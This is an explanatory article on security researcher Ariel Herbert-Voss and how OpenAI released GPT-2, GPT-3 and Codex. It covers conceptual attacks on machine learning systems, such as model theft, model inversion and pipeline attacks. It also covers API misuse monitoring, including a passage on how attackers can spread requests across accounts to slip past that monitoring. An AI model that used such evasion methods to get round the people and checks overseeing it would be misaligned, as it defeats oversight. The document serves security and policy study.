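# Ariel Herbert-Voss on the staged release of powerful AI models

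## Who Herbert-Voss is and what the choice of release involves

Ariel Herbert-Voss, often called Ari, is a security researcher who studies how people attack machine learning systems and how they might use such systems to attack others. Herbert-Voss joined OpenAI in 2019 as its first security research hire, co-wrote the company's report on releasing the language model GPT-2, and in 2023 co-founded RunSybil, which sells automated security testing.

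A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. A model that can draft an email can also draft a fraudulent one, so a company that has trained a powerful model has to decide who gets it, in what form and how soon. Herbert-Voss has had some part in three debates about this. The first was over GPT-2, and the second was over its successor GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, both of which OpenAI kept on its own servers. The third, in 2025 and 2026, was about freely downloadable models and about models that their makers restrict because the models are good at hacking.

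### Career

Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*, relies largely on Herbert-Voss's own account. Herbert-Voss grew up in a mostly Mormon community in Utah, got into the online hacker scene at school, and backed away from it after friends "started getting arrested". Herbert-Voss then did doctoral work at Harvard on machine learning and ways to make algorithms more efficient.

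During those years Herbert-Voss helped run the AI Village, a space for AI security at DEF CON, the large hacker conference held each summer in Las Vegas. Herbert-Voss is listed as "co-founder and co-organizer" in conference biographies from 2019 and 2020, but the AI Village names one founder, Sven Cattell, who started it in 2018. The difference may just be wording.

The move to OpenAI began with GPT-2, which the company announced in February 2019. Herbert-Voss told Goldman that the model changed the economics of running a hacking campaign, and described sending a couple of demonstrations to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy. Both were worried about misuse and asked Herbert-Voss to come and do security research.

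The exact date of Herbert-Voss's move to OpenAI is hard to establish. The GPT-2 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), still gives Herbert-Voss's affiliation as Harvard University, with a Harvard email address, although the final version came out nine months after GPT-2 was announced. A year later, the speaker's biography for *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Herbert-Voss, 2020) listed both posts, senior research scientist at OpenAI and doctoral student at Harvard. Herbert-Voss eventually left Harvard without the degree. An affiliation line can lag behind a change of job, so the Harvard address does not rule out a start at OpenAI in 2019. But the GPT-2 report lists Herbert-Voss as an outside author, after four OpenAI employees.

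Herbert-Voss stayed about three years and left because of concerns about how hostile people might use language models. RunSybil, which Herbert-Voss founded with Vlad Ionescu, began as a research project. Ionescu had led red teams at Meta, groups that attack their own employer's systems to find weak points before outsiders do.

### Forms of release

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without involving its maker. With API access, the maker instead keeps the weights on its own servers, users send requests over the internet, and the maker can log, limit or refuse them. In the conference slides *Machine Learning Model Hardening For Fun and Profit*, Herbert-Voss (2018) divided most industrial uses similarly, into models that run on the customer's site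 and models behind an API.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Staged release, in the 2019 sense, means publishing smaller versions of a model first and using the time between versions to study risks and benefits. In a monitored release, the maker watches how people use the model and can withdraw access. In a restricted release, only approved users, such as security teams, get access.

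| Form of release | What the maker can still see | What the maker can undo | What an outside researcher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Only what users choose to make public | Nothing, since copies stay in circulation | Run the model, retrain it, examine its internal workings, repeat a test years later |
| Staged | Public uses of the versions already out, and whatever partners report | Nothing for those versions, though it can delay the next | All of the above with the smaller versions; the larger ones only by arrangement |
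| API access | Requests and answers, if it keeps logs | Future use, by changing the model or closing the service | Send prompts and study the answers, within the maker's limits |
| Monitored | Requests and answers, and patterns across a user's account | That user's future access, but not answers already given | The same as with an API, at some risk that a security test looks like abuse |
| Restricted | Who the users are, and their requests if the model stays on its servers | An approval, and with it future access if the maker kept the weights | Very little without approval, beyond checking what the maker publishes |

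These forms overlap. Staged release is a series of open-weight releases in order of size, and each step is as final as any other open release. The maker keeps control only over what it has not yet published. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI separately gave research partners access to the larger versions by sharing the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, providing a secure interface for drawing samples from it, or both. Monitoring usually depends on an API, but somebody still has to build a system that examines the logs. A maker can also combine restriction with monitoring by choosing its users and then watching them.

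An API can still leak information about a model and its training data. In slides from 2018, Herbert-Voss described the kinds of leak known at the time. In model theft, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a second model on the queries and predictions until it behaves much like the first. In model inversion, an attacker who has only a person's name uses a facial recognition service's predictions and confidence scores to reconstruct an image of that person from the training data. In a third attack, the attacker searches a model's outputs for memorised data in a known format, such as a credit card number. Encrypting the data does not stop these attacks, because they use statistical relationships that most encryption methods leave intact.

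Herbert-Voss advised companies to give users the bare minimum of information, add some noise to predictions, cap the number of queries, and consider answering with the pooled output of several models. The most reliable protection at the time was differential privacy, a family of methods that ensure that adding or removing one record barely changes what a model returns. The slides covered neural networks in general, a year before GPT-2, so they do not show how easily someone could copy a large language model today. But limiting queries and precision to prevent copying also hinders researchers who use a model through an API, because they need many queries and precise answers to measure its failures.

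Outsiders are mostly limited to prompting a model. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes experiments with prompts as an accessible way to explore a model for people who cannot get at its inner workings. Under a restricted release, outsiders may not be able to do even that. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, in 2026. ISACA's *Taking the Myth Out of Claude Mythos* judged that benchmarks and detailed case studies backed the model's results on open-source software. Outsiders had less evidence for assessing its results on closed-source programs.

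### The 2019 DEF CON talk

On 9 August 2019, while the staged release of GPT-2 was still under way, Herbert-Voss (2019) argued in the DEF CON talk *Don't Red-Team AI Like a Chump* that most of the popular attacks on AI mistakenly targeted the algorithm and ignored the system around it. The standard case is the adversarial example, an input altered very slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Herbert-Voss's slides from the year before included a picture to which a model gave equal scores for "dog" and "fried chicken".

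Such tricks are real, but they require an unusual kind of attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that most attackers who matter in practice cannot make tiny changes to a model's input, and that those who can change the input at all have no reason to keep the changes tiny. A defence against tiny changes therefore guarantees no protection against the most likely attacks. The paper concludes that securing machine learning is a question of systems security, the study of how whole software systems hold up under attack.

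Herbert-Voss's abstract used facial detection and self-driving cars as its main examples and presented the data processing pipeline as the primary target for red-teamers. The pipeline collects and prepares raw data, trains a model on it, and later carries users' queries in and predictions out. An attacker who controls part of it may not need to know any of the model's mathematics. In *BSides/AI Village slide decks*, rharang, a colleague who had spoken at the AI Village on hacking facial recognition, recommended Herbert-Voss's talk on "attacking entire systems" and admitted to being arguably the sort of chump Herbert-Voss had in mind.

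Herbert-Voss returned to the theme at the Black Hat security conference in August 2020. Veracode's *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, an attendee's account, describes some of the cases. In one, attackers used Twitter bots to sway automated cryptocurrency trading. They did not alter the trading algorithm, but posted messages that it read as input. The company fixed the problem with a list of approved inputs. Another group published fake Android apps to observe how real people behaved, then trained a model to imitate them and evade fraud detection.

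Herbert-Voss recommended defending against attacks by filtering inputs, checking data against a second source and rounding off the numbers that users see. Veracode reported that these steps cut attacks by about 85%, but did not explain how many systems that covered or how anyone counted the attacks, so the figure is best taken as a speaker's estimate.

Herbert-Voss's abstract does not connect the talk to release, so the connection here is an inference. If attackers work on whole systems, testing the model alone before release measures only part of the risk. The maker would also want to know what software people will connect the model to, who can feed it data, how many tries an attacker gets, and whether anyone would notice an attack. A maker that offers an API has built much of that surrounding system and can test it, but one that publishes weights can only guess what others will build later.

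This inference has a gap, because the talk was about AI systems as targets, while the argument over release is mostly about AI systems as tools for attacking something else. The reasoning still seems to apply, since a threat actor (a person or group that might misuse a model) also needs a working operation around the model to do much harm with it. That makes the risk of an open model harder to measure, and it may also make the risk smaller than a test of the model alone would suggest.

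### The record and RunSybil's interest

Herbert-Voss has left no long statement on how companies should release models. The evidence comes in pieces of quite different quality.

The joint papers are the most careful part of Herbert-Voss's public record, but also the hardest to attribute to one person. The GPT-2 report lists fifteen authors in descending order of contribution, and Herbert-Voss is fifth. This is good evidence that Herbert-Voss did real work on the report and was willing to sign it, but weak evidence that any given sentence was Herbert-Voss's own view. The slides and abstracts are more personal, but they are short and concern attacks and defences.

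There are few direct quotations from Herbert-Voss. In *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*, Goldman (2024) quotes Herbert-Voss at DEF CON in 2024: "As these models get more powerful, we need to focus on establishing secure practices." The remark came in a discussion of security flaws in the software that companies were building around language models, so it is not evidence of a view on open weights.

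Reports of talks are less direct evidence of Herbert-Voss's views. The most important talk is a keynote at the Black Hat Asia conference on 24 April 2026, which Business Wire announced under the title "From Prompt Tricks to Autonomous Hackers". Digital Today's coverage relied on a story in The Register, and daily.dev's *Parsing Agentic Offensive Security's Existential Threat* is an unsigned summary of an article in Dark Reading. Both accounts are thirdhand, so their emphasis may come from a reporter or an editor.

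TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026) is the weakest source but also one of the most informative. It is a machine-made summary of an interview and contains no verbatim quotations. The claim that Herbert-Voss built OpenAI's first system for monitoring API customers comes from this summary. Its outline of Herbert-Voss's career agrees with Goldman's article, which is some reassurance, but its finer points need the label "according to a summary" each time.

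Since 2023 Herbert-Voss has also had a financial interest in the subject. RunSybil's product, Sybil, is an AI agent that runs continuous penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. It probes live applications from outside, without their source code. Most companies pay human testers to run such tests once or twice a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security with AI agents* (2026). RunSybil bases its sales argument on attackers' growing use of AI. In its job advertisement *Security Software Engineer* (2026), the company writes that adversaries are adopting AI and that it is putting offensive security "into the hands of defenders". Herbert-Voss's warnings that AI makes attacks cheaper therefore also give companies a reason to buy Sybil.

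The company raised $40 million in March 2026. Khosla Ventures, whose founder Vinod Khosla made an early bet on OpenAI, led the round. Goldman lists the Anthology Fund, a fund of Anthropic and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, among the other investors. Menlo may also have invested directly, since SiliconANGLE names the firm and the fund separately and Menlo includes RunSybil in its portfolio.

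None of this shows that Herbert-Voss's warnings are wrong. Herbert-Voss was already working on the misuse of language models in 2019, four years before there was a product to sell. The tie to Anthropic calls for more care, because Anthropic is one of RunSybil's backers and Herbert-Voss publicly assessed its model Claude Mythos in Singapore about five weeks after news of the funding.

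## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given a few lines, the model could continue them for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI's best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which included a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It often took several tries to get text that good, but no earlier model had produced anything as coherent.

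*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, traces how OpenAI came to hold GPT-2 back. Staff experimented with the model during 2018 and talked to others about it, and some people urged them not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. OpenAI also had a rival in Google, whose researchers in January 2019 listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar design. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion first.

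### Four releases in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions. It said it would discuss its release strategy again in six months, but did not yet promise to release the other three. OpenAI first called the plan a staged release in May, so it worked out at least some of the method as it went along.

| Release | Parameters | What happened before the next release |
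|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, held a dinner on publication norms |
| May | 355 million | Outside partners began studying the larger versions; researchers in Seattle built a similar model for writing fake news |
| 20 August | 774 million | Partners tested credibility and extremist uses; other groups published models of about the same size as the largest GPT-2 |
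| 5 November | 1.5 billion | (Final release) |

Older accounts give the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, which were OpenAI's original figures. By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

### The case for waiting

Solaiman and colleagues observe that larger models tend to write coherent text more reliably, which also makes them more useful to someone who wants to deceive people. OpenAI therefore released the GPT-2 models from smallest to largest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large models, describes the aim as to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

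To judge the risk, Solaiman and colleagues sorted threat actors into three tiers. The lowest tier is people with little skill or money, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. People in the middle tier can program moderately well and could build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The highest tier is "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for governments.

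OpenAI monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the press coverage in February and which had declined by the May release. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. But it thought the most advanced actors were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2. These actors were also the hardest to observe, so the monitoring was best at finding the people least able to do harm.

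This way of ranking attackers comes from information security, which is Herbert-Voss's field, but the report does not show who wrote which part. Herbert-Voss's 2026 remark to Goldman, that GPT-2 "changes everything about the economics" of a cyber campaign, is about cost instead. Goldman does not describe the hacking demonstrations that led to the job at OpenAI.

Phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, is probably the clearest example of the economic point. A scammer can send everyone the same crude email, which costs almost nothing but fools few people, or write a different message for each victim, which works better but takes hours. If a model can write passable variations for almost nothing, some campaigns that used to lose money become worth running. Herbert-Voss did not spell this out to Goldman, so this is only one reading of a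 short remark made seven years after the release. It fits what OpenAI saw in 2019, when some online discussion was about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. A fall in costs is also hard to detect by looking for incidents, because the first campaigns to benefit would look like ordinary spam.

The report also discusses benefits at length. Language models can help people write prose, poetry and code, and help researchers find biases in a dataset. According to OpenAI, by July 2019 a company had already built a code-completion tool on GPT-2 and researchers had adapted the model for dialogue systems. Benefits are easier to count than harms because people advertise the useful tools they build.

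### What the partners and OpenAI found

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied uses by extremists. The University of Oregon worked on ways to measure bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of texts). Shevlane notes that the licence barred partners from using the model outside the agreed project or passing it on.

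Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell surveys. In results that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones readers saw, as a disinformation operation might, and the 72% would probably have been lower without that selection.

In a later survey, readers gave text from the 355-million version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small gain of 0.19 points between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest model. This argument is reasonable but limited, because the earlier gain was more than three times as large and OpenAI had already published the 774-million version. The survey also measured only how credible readers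 found a text, while a spammer may care more about how many bad drafts the model produces for each good one.

The detection tests were less encouraging. In one, Solaiman and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs. When GPT-2 sampled each word from its full range of predictions, the classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 sampled from only the 40 most likely next words, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%, so someone who knew this and wanted to evade detection would use the full range.

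For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the largest GPT-2's output from the web pages used in GPT-2's training. It detected about 95% of the generated text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

The gap between those numbers is wider than it looks, because people write most of the text on a platform. Suppose a site receives a million posts, a model wrote 1% of them, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written posts. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so only about one flag in six is correct. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten flags in eleven are correct. OpenAI concluded that detectors need to be combined with human judgement and metadata, meaning information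 about a post other than its words.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each. Detectors did poorly on the output but could still give an expert reasonable suspicion that somebody was using a model. OpenAI summarised the study as evidence that extremist groups can misuse GPT-2. The study shows that such misuse is technically possible, but in its summary OpenAI mentioned no group that had done it and no test of whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

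OpenAI also probed the model for gender, racial and religious bias. It published the results with a warning that the probes were not comprehensive.

### Whether the waiting worked

A staged release can reduce harm only if misuse shows up in the time between releases, defenders use that time, small models are a fair guide to large ones, and nobody else publishes an equivalent model first.

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The releases were about three months apart. A criminal group would have had to notice the model, learn to use it, run a campaign and get caught within that time for the evidence to affect the next decision. OpenAI's finding is therefore some evidence against immediate, widespread abuse by amateurs, but very little against slower or better-hidden misuse.

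The small models' results predicted the large models' results fairly well on the things OpenAI measured. As the models grew, their text became more credible and harder to detect, with no sudden jump. But size turned out to be a poor measure of danger. Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, was about as large as GPT-2, but its makers had trained it on news articles. A user could give it a headline and a web address, and it would write a matching story. In tests, people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Shevlane therefore doubts that it made sense to use parameter count to match a model like Grover to OpenAI's release schedule. The Middlebury study also suggests that size is a poor measure of danger, since anyone with a published version of GPT-2 could fine-tune it for a purpose OpenAI had never tested.

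Defenders used some of the time. Grover's makers, for example, finished their model and a set of detectors between April and late May. But OpenAI fell behind on its own research questions. Cameron told Shevlane that a colleague pointed out in April that "we are nowhere near where we need to be" on the research needed for good release decisions. Detectors are more accurate when trained on a large model's output, which is a reason to publish the model, but publishing a detector helps evaders test their text against it.

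The behaviour of other laboratories put the most strain on the plan. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several of these and other developers delayed or limited their own releases. Hugging Face, a company that supports open-source AI, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights.

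Other groups also released large language models. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, the Brown University students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put a 1.5-billion-parameter replica online. It was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. In September, a team at Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was easier to steer towards a chosen style. Grover's makers then released their largest version too, reasoning that similar models were already available.

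Students could afford to replicate GPT-2 partly because Google's cloud division gave away computing time on the company's own chips. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted people to publish papers using them. The Brown project used about $500,000 worth of computing time, though Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and thought a patient person could have trained one model for under $10,000. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months longer to download something like the largest GPT-2.

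A staged release also requires the developer to keep the unreleased weights from leaking. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a later case in which Stability AI did not. In 2022 the company offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

### Connor Leahy's replica

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used roughly $43,000 worth of Google's computing time. Leahy told Shevlane that he had at first seen OpenAI as a large organisation hoarding information, and that its secrecy had made the project more attractive: "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?"

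Jack Clark and two or so of the GPT-2 researchers called Leahy and went through the possible misuses, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the harms more seriously after that but still meant to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little direct harm. The researcher thought it was important, though, that people could delay a release over safety worries without others mocking or overtaking them, because a future model might be truly dangerous. This persuaded Leahy at once, and he kept his model private.

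The replica was far weaker than the original, so publishing it would probably have made little practical difference. The episode is better evidence about norms. A stranger with no obligation to OpenAI decided not to publish after two conversations, which suggests that the appeal to caution could work. But it took a personal call from OpenAI's head of policy, and the Brown students got no reply when they emailed some of the GPT-2 authors for technical advice.

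### Hype and access

Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* reported that critics called the policy a publicity stunt and said it hurt scientists who lacked the resources to replicate the work. OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement, and some researchers resented that reporters could try the model first. Others said the method was ordinary, and one mocked the idea that GPT-2 was dangerous by noting that it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8.

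Shevlane explains well why the charge of self-promotion was hard to rebut. A model is worth delaying only if it can do something new, so a laboratory that warns about its own model is also claiming a scientific advance, and observers cannot easily tell the warning from the claim. OpenAI staff admitted to Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. Cameron defended it by arguing that progress would speed up, and that researchers would not be ready in five years if they did not start changing their publication norms while it seemed "like a big joke". This only partly answers the charge, since a symbolic gesture can also be good publicity.

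The complaint about access is stronger, because the restrictions helped cause the replications. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, said OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration of a mid-sized model, without the weights or any way to change how it picked words. They could not do their research on those terms, so they built their own model. The Brown students had also initially wanted to study GPT-2. Zellers thought the greatest danger was keeping researchers out, since they would be unable to respond when an adversary built something better. He sent Grover's largest version to researchers who emailed him, after a quick search for their names.

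An OpenAI policy employee replied that knowledge of machine learning helps with detection but is little use for predicting how someone might use a model "in East Africa to topple governments". OpenAI was consulting disinformation specialists about that. The reply is fair, and two of the four partnerships were on social questions of this kind. But four groups could not examine the model as thoroughly as hundreds of outside researchers, many of whom were also social scientists.

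Solaiman and colleagues conceded much of this in their recommendations. They asked AI developers to build frameworks for weighing the risks and benefits of publication, which they had found hard to do themselves. They also called for better ways for outside groups to take part in risk analysis, and for channels for organisations to tell one another about unpublished models. OpenAI had struggled even to find out whom to contact at other laboratories. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later went further and proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out of the next model.

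## GPT-3 and Codex behind a monitored API

OpenAI's next large language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. On 11 June it announced an API through which selected customers could send text to GPT-3 and get text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by contrasting the company's earlier decision to withhold a text generator for fear of misuse with its new plan to sell one to businesses.

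### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Only large companies could have afforded to run the models themselves, while a hosted service would also reach small ones. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to an open model that "turns out to have harmful applications".

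The argument about small companies is the weakest of the three, because OpenAI could have published the weights and also run a hosted service. The arguments about money and safety both favoured keeping the weights private, so it is unclear from the decision which mattered more.

OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking how risky and open-ended it was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. A tool that turns any prompt into unlimited text is easy to abuse, so OpenAI looked for restrictions such as a fixed topic, a cap on length, a content filter or a person who checks the output. It cut off customers for spam, harassment or deception, and for doing too little to stop their own users from misusing the model.

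In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, in order of model size. With GPT-3, it planned to "broaden access over time". It gave access to a few people first and then to more, and it could remove any of them. "Staged release" has since come to cover both approaches, and it no longer has a precise meaning. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, for example, applies the term both to GPT-2's four sizes and to Stability AI's plan to host Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) used another term, "iterative deployment", for putting increasingly capable models into people's hands and learning from how they are used.

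In 2019 OpenAI had to estimate the risks of a large model from smaller ones. With an API, it could watch people use the large model itself. But it could learn about a harm this way only after customers had access, and outsiders could not check its logs.

### The misuse assessment of GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, contains the work on misuse that can most clearly be credited to Herbert-Voss. According to its list of contributions, Herbert-Voss "conducted the threat analysis of malicious use". The list names ten other people as the paper's writers, so the wording of the analysis may not be Herbert-Voss's.

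The assessment follows a standard method from information security, which treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. It covers possible misuses, the people who might attempt them, and their incentives. The misuses include phishing, spam, misinformation, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. All of these require somebody to write convincing text, which limits how much of it an operation can produce.

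OpenAI had continued the forum monitoring that Solaiman and colleagues described in 2019. Since the first wave of discussion about GPT-2, it had found fewer experiments and no successful deployments. Brown and colleagues concluded that attackers of low and moderate skill posed no immediate threat, though much more reliable models could change that.

Government-backed groups do not plan operations on public forums, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment yet, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models wrote better text than existing methods, and ways of controlling their output were still crude.

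The section on incentives is the closest to Herbert-Voss's later remark about the economics of a hacking campaign. Brown and colleagues expected language models to make phishing even cheaper, but noted that a disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time still needs a person to filter its output. Somebody would have to read all of a thousand posts to find the ten that are nonsense. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimated that GPT-3 can generate a hundred pages for a few cents' worth of electricity. At that price, most of the remaining cost is checking the output, so a more reliable model could help an attacker more than a more eloquent one.

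The assessment predicted that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors. This seems to have been right, since by early 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The assessment proposed mitigation research, prototyping and coordination with other developers. It did not recommend any form of release, so it is not evidence that Herbert-Voss argued for the API.

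### Codex

OpenAI's July 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues) describes Codex, a GPT model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI offered versions of Codex through its API, and GitHub used one in its coding assistant, Copilot.

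Herbert-Voss is one of the paper's 58 authors, but the author list does not show who worked on the security analysis. The analysis ranks threat actors the same way as the GPT-3 paper and refers readers to that paper, which is consistent with Herbert-Voss having worked on the analysis but does not prove it. Other people at OpenAI also worked on such questions. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out a broader method for finding the hazards of Codex, and Herbert-Voss is not one of its five authors.

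Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not make it materially easier to develop malware. It struggled to write the malicious inputs that attackers use to take over databases and command lines. It was also worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary scanning tools, which check code against a list of known mistakes. These tools tend to miss flaws that depend on context, such as a program that lets the wrong user perform an action, but Chen and colleagues expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding them. RunSybil now works on a closely related problem. According to TBPN Digest's summary, its product has repeatedly found decade-old flaws in how software checks users' identities, which most scanners miss.

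One possible exception was malware that keeps changing its form. Antivirus programs often recognise a malicious file by comparing it with known samples, so a model that writes the same program differently each time could evade them. Chen and colleagues thought that limiting the number of requests and monitoring for abuse could manage the threat in the near term, but warned that the effectiveness of such measures "may scale sublinearly as more capable models are developed", meaning the safeguards may not keep pace with the models.

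OpenAI's forum monitoring suggests a more basic limit: an API's maker cannot see what people do with somebody else's model, so its logs may miss the people it most wants to watch. OpenAI found no mention on the forums of using language models to write malware, but people were keen to automate coding and were most enthusiastic about models that anyone could download.

Monitoring for malicious users also does little to prevent unintended harm. When Chen and colleagues asked Codex for code to set up encryption, the code often used clearly insecure settings, and larger versions of the model were not reliably better. A programmer who copied such code into a product would not have broken any of OpenAI's rules.

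### A request to lock a file system

According to TBPN Digest's summary of a March 2026 interview, the first monitoring system Herbert-Voss built at OpenAI checked whether API customers followed the company's terms of service. The episode notes from TBPN, the live technology show that broadcast the interview, confirm that Herbert-Voss discussed working on GPT-3 and Codex and founding a company to protect against malicious uses of AI, but they do not mention the monitoring system. The notes also misspell the new company's name as "RunCivil", so they are probably only a rough guide to the conversation, which lasted about ten minutes.

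While reviewing anonymised model outputs, Herbert-Voss found a request for help locking a file system. Herbert-Voss had no way to tell whether the request was educational or malicious.

The case is hard because the same code can serve legitimate and criminal purposes. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Its core is a short routine that encrypts each file in a folder, and Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote such routines easily. A student of malware might want one, and so might a programmer building a tool to protect private documents. Whether its use is extortion depends on who owns the files, who keeps the key and whether the owner agreed, and a request need not mention any of this.

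A monitor can refuse the request, allow it or look for more information. Refusing turns away the student, while an extortionist can probably find similar code elsewhere. Asking about the purpose works only if the user answers honestly. The user's other requests are more informative, since someone who also wants to delete backups and write a ransom note is probably planning extortion. But a reviewer who sees only outputs, anonymised to protect customers' privacy, may not be able to tell that those requests came from the same user.

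The rarity of malicious requests makes monitoring harder, as the rarity of generated text does for detectors of GPT-2's output. In an invented example, an API receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, so a reviewer finds one malicious request in roughly every 106 alarms. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 336 hours. If many of the malicious requests resemble the file-locking request, a reviewer will not be able to judge them in two minutes.

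Misuse is much easier to detect by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that each send 100, and five of those accounts send 20 malicious requests apiece. An innocent account then triggers about one false alarm on average, while each malicious account triggers about twenty alarms. Sending reviewers only the accounts with ten or more alarms would catch all five and flag almost no innocent ones. OpenAI later adopted a similar approach. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as looking for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", using both automated systems and human reviewers. OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

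But the example wrongly assumes that false alarms occur at random. A professional penetration tester will set off the filter repeatedly for legitimate reasons. An attacker can also spread the work over a hundred accounts so that no single account shows a pattern.

### Why Herbert-Voss left

According to the TBPN Digest summary, Herbert-Voss left because OpenAI had no credible answer to what would happen when hostile people got access to powerful models. Blocking them one at a time was whack-a-mole against an asymmetric threat. In the file-locking case, for example, the company has to judge every request correctly, while a blocked user can open another account or move to another model.

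Goldman's article dates the change of mind to 2022. Herbert-Voss told Goldman that by then it was becoming clear how quickly hacking capabilities could develop once powerful language models were widely available, including to malicious actors. The two accounts agree, but both come from March 2026, four years later and in the week RunSybil announced its funding, so they are best read as Herbert-Voss's retrospective explanation. The Codex paper offers some support from the time, since it warned in 2021 that monitoring might not keep up.

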